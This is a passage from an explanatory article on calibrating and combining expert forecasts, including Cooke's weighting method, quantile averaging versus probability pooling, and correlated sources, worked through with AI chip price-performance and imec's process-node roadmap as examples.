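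A simple correction is to adjust the width of experts' ranges based on how often their past ranges contained the truth. If errors follow a normal distribution, a 90% range extends 1.645 standard deviations to either side of the median, and a 60% range extends 0.842. So if experts' "90%" ranges have contained the truth only 60% of the time, those ranges need to be 1.645 ÷ 0.842 ≈ 1.95 times as wide.

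| How often "90%" ranges contained the truth | Widen by |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1.3 |
| 70% | 1.6 |
| 60% | 1.95 |
| 50% | 2.4 |

Forecasts of growth should be widened on a logarithmic scale. Suppose an expert expects performance per dollar to grow 8-fold, with a 90% range of 4 to 16. Each end differs from the median by a factor of 2. Multiplying the range's logarithmic width by 1.95 turns that factor into 2^1.95 ≈ 3.9, so the new range is 2.1 to 31. Widening on an ordinary scale would give a range of about −2 to 22, but performance per dollar can't be negative.

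The hit rate has to come from enough forecasts. If an expert's ranges contain the truth 80% of the time in the long run, there is still about a 12% chance that they will contain it in six or fewer of ten forecasts, and doubling their width would then make them too wide. The correction also assumes that the median is about right. Even if the superforecasters' range for the 2024 price of computation had been twice as wide, it would have missed Epoch AI's estimate, because most of them had started from an outdated price. Ranges computed from past forecasting errors, such as those for a random walk, already include this kind of correction and shouldn't be widened again.

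### Cooke's method

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who studies expert judgement, developed a way to give more influence to experts who are better calibrated on test questions. Researchers mix these questions, whose answers they know or will soon learn, with questions about the future. A study of foodborne illness used 14 test questions, according to Resources, a magazine from the research institute Resources for the Future. As a test question about AI chips, researchers might ask for the average price of an H200 last quarter.

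For each question, the expert gives a 5% value, a median and a 95% value. These divide the possible answers into four bins, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. Cooke's accuracy score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would match those percentages at least as badly. With *N* questions, it comes from the statistic

2*N* × Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*)

where *s* is the actual share of true values in each bin and *p* is the expected share. For large *N*, this approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

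Here are two invented experts who each answered ten test questions:

| Expert | Below 5% value | 5% value to median | Median to 95% value | Above 95% value | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.10 |

An expert could get a good accuracy score by always giving very wide ranges, so the method also scores informativeness, which is higher for narrower ranges. Marti, Mazzuchi and Cooke explain in *Are Performance Weights Beneficial* that each expert's weight combines the two scores. If experts A and B are equally informative, A gets 89% of the weight.

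*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) tested the method on 530 experts and 580 test questions. The baseline was a simple average of the experts' medians. Combining the experts' full distributions with equal weights and taking the median of the result was 46% better than the baseline, and doing the same with Cooke's weights was 65% better. So most of the gain came from asking for ranges, which takes less work than writing good test questions. A draft (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) gave 29% and 58% for the same comparisons, which would make the weights about as valuable as the ranges.

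There are several objections to the method. A and B differ in only two answers out of ten, yet one gets eight times the weight of the other. Weights also look better than they are if researchers test them on the questions used to set them. And much of the favourable evidence comes from Cooke and his co-authors.

*Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) compares a Bayesian method for combining experts' estimates with equal weighting and with Cooke's method. Across 45 studies, it puts the probability that the Bayesian method beats equal weighting at 99.9%, but the probability that it beats Cooke's at only 66%. Cooke's method therefore held up fairly well in a test designed by researchers with a rival method.

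The biggest difficulty for chips is finding suitable test questions. An expert who knows last quarter's prices may still have poor judgement about 2036, and questions about the same product aren't independent tests. With only ten or so questions, it is safer to use the answers to decide how much to widen everyone's ranges, and then weight the experts equally.

### Combining two experts who disagree

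Suppose one expert expects price-performance to grow 15% a year for ten years and another expects 50%. The first expects a 4-fold improvement over the decade and the second a 58-fold one. The arithmetic mean of these improvements is 31-fold and the geometric mean is 15-fold. These correspond to growth of 41% and 31% a year, rates that neither expert expects.

The average also depends mostly on the higher forecast. If the second expert raises her forecast from 50% to 60% a year, the average rises from 31 to 57, while the geometric mean rises only from 15 to 21. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) finds that errors in experts' single-number forecasts are very fat-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are fairly common. With such errors, adding more experts may not stabilize the average.

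Combining the experts' whole distributions keeps more information. The two main ways to do this are pooling probabilities, which means averaging the probabilities the experts give each outcome, and averaging quantiles, which means averaging their 5% values, medians, 95% values and so on. In this example, each expert gives a 90% range from half to twice their median, and the quantiles are averaged on a logarithmic scale.

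| Forecast | Median | 90% range | Chance of a 10- to 25-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow expert | 4× | 2–8× | 2% |
| Fast expert | 58× | 29–115× | 2% |
| Pooled probabilities | 15× | 2.4–99× | 2% |
| Averaged quantiles | 15× | 7.6–31× | 72% |

Both experts think a gain of 10- to 25-fold is very unlikely, but averaging their quantiles makes it the most likely result. Pooling their probabilities keeps the two peaks, one near 4 and one near 58, though its median of 15 is just as misleading. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) gives a similar example with two normal distributions. When experts disagree this much, it's better to report both scenarios with their probabilities. Someone planning a data centre can then check whether the plan works with a 4-fold gain and with a 58-fold one.

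Logarithmic pooling, a third method, averages the logarithms of the odds. In this example it gives the same result as averaging quantiles. It is more useful for yes-or-no questions. If one expert gives a 1% chance that a successor to CMOS will be in mass production by 2036 and another gives 30%, the ordinary average is 15.5% and the logarithmic pool is about 6%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that this method takes experts seriously when they assign a low probability. This helps if the first expert knows of a specific obstacle but hurts if he is simply overconfident.

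Researchers disagree about whether it is generally better to pool experts' probabilities or average their quantiles. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, cites work in which averaging quantiles did better, partly because pooled probabilities tend to be too spread out. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) notes that pooling makes ranges too wide if every expert is well calibrated, but averaging quantiles can leave them too narrow if the experts are overconfident. It proposes a compromise between the two methods.

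For chips, the choice between averaging quantiles and pooling should depend on why the experts disagree. Averaging quantiles suits experts who expect the same kind of progress and differ only in their estimates of its rate. If one thinks designers have run out of ideas and the other doesn't, pooling is better, because at most one of them can be right. Forecasters should also be careful about widening ranges before pooling, because the disagreement between the experts may already make the pooled range wide enough. Widening both experts' ranges 1.95-fold would stretch the pooled range from 2.4–99 to 1.4–166.

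### Shared sources and incentives

Ten experts who all read the same report can be wrong together. If each expert's error has the same variance and any two errors have correlation *ρ*, averaging *n* experts is only as accurate as averaging this many independent ones:

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

With a correlation of 0.5, ten experts are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of experts is worth more than two.

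Experts with the same employer often have correlated errors. For example, StatNano (2022) quotes Sri Samavedam, who leads CMOS technologies at imec, as expecting transistors to remain very important for most general-purpose computing. Someone who already relies on imec's roadmap shouldn't count his view as independent evidence. Researchers can reduce the problem by asking experts for their sources, grouping those who share a source and giving each group the weight of a single expert.

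Experts may also have something to gain from their forecasts. A chipmaker that announces an ambitious product for 2028 may persuade customers to wait for it instead of buying from a competitor. But if it misses a delivery date in a signed contract, it may lose those customers, so promises about the next product deserve more trust than plans for the 2030s.

Academics have incentives too. NNCTA used the experts' cost estimates to argue for more public spending on successors to CMOS, and researchers in that field would benefit from the money. Enthusiasm may also affect estimates when no money is at stake. *Past speculations of the future* cites an analysis of German and Austrian technology surveys in which people who rated themselves most knowledgeable tended to be more optimistic than those who rated themselves somewhat lower.

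Concern for their reputation can bias experts' forecasts the other way. In Quartz's *Is solar power getting cheaper*, the energy researcher Ajay Gambhir says that experts risk being "laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in costs over ten years, even though solar power costs have fallen that much. An 80% fall over ten years is a fivefold improvement, or 17% a year. AI chips have improved much faster, so chip experts probably feel less of this pressure. It's better to correct for bias by comparing a company's or an expert's earlier forecasts with what happened than by subtracting a fixed amount.

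### Forecasts that depend on peace or funding

Many chip forecasts assume no war over Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of its advanced chips. Suppose an expert gives a well-calibrated 90% range on that assumption, and there is a 10% chance of a war that stops production. The range then has an 81% to 91% chance of containing the truth, depending on how a war affects prices. If war always led to a result below the range, the chance of such a result would rise from 5% to 14.5% (0.9 × 5% + 10%).

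Experts often leave such assumptions unstated, and averaging a forecast that includes the risk of war with one that excludes it gives a number with no clear meaning. Interviewers can avoid this by asking everyone to assume peace and then estimating the probability of war separately. Chip engineers have no special knowledge of that probability, so somebody else should supply it. Savage and colleagues propose a similar approach, in which technical experts take turns improving a forecast with experts on public policy and technology adoption.

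Continued funding is another common assumption. The estimates of $100 million and $1 billion for a successor to CMOS describe what would be possible if someone paid. rebuilding.tech's *Reforming the National Semiconductor Technology Center* points out that the American centre set up to help new chip technologies reach the market began with only five years of funding. If there is a 50% chance that anyone will spend the $1 billion by 2032 and a 30% chance that the technology then succeeds, the chance of success by this route is 15%.

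### How to read a published chip forecast

The same checks work for forecasts that were not collected through interviews, such as imec's May 2026 roadmap, in which the A3 process node arrives in 2038.

1. Find out which quantity the forecast is about. Here it is the size of logic circuits, which would be about 2.1 times as dense as at the A10 node. The roadmap doesn't give a price or a speed in FLOP/s.
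2. Check the starting point. A10 isn't due until 2030 or 2031, so the starting point for the implied growth of 10% a year is itself a forecast.
3. Look for a probability and for hidden conditions. The roadmap has no probabilities, because roadmaps are partly targets. It assumes that stacked transistors (CFETs) will work in mass production and that chipmakers will keep paying for new nodes.
4. Count the independent sources. imec prepared the roadmap with six of the industry's main companies, so a similar date from one of them would add little. All of them also benefit if investors expect steady progress.
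5. Compare the forecast with earlier versions. imec's date for A3 has already slipped by three years, and the first commercial CFETs, now expected in 2036, would arrive only two years before it.
6. Turn the result into a range. Another three-year slip would move the date to 2041. The 90% range might be 2037 to 2050, if chipmakers reach this density at all, and there is perhaps a 20% chance that they won't.

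The last step is a judgement, and another reader might reasonably choose 2045 or 2055 as the latest date. Reaching the density in 2037 would mean growth of 12% a year since A10, compared with 7% for 2041 and 4% for 2050. A company deciding which chips to buy before 2036 can ignore the difference between these dates, because A3 is unlikely to be available by then on any of them.
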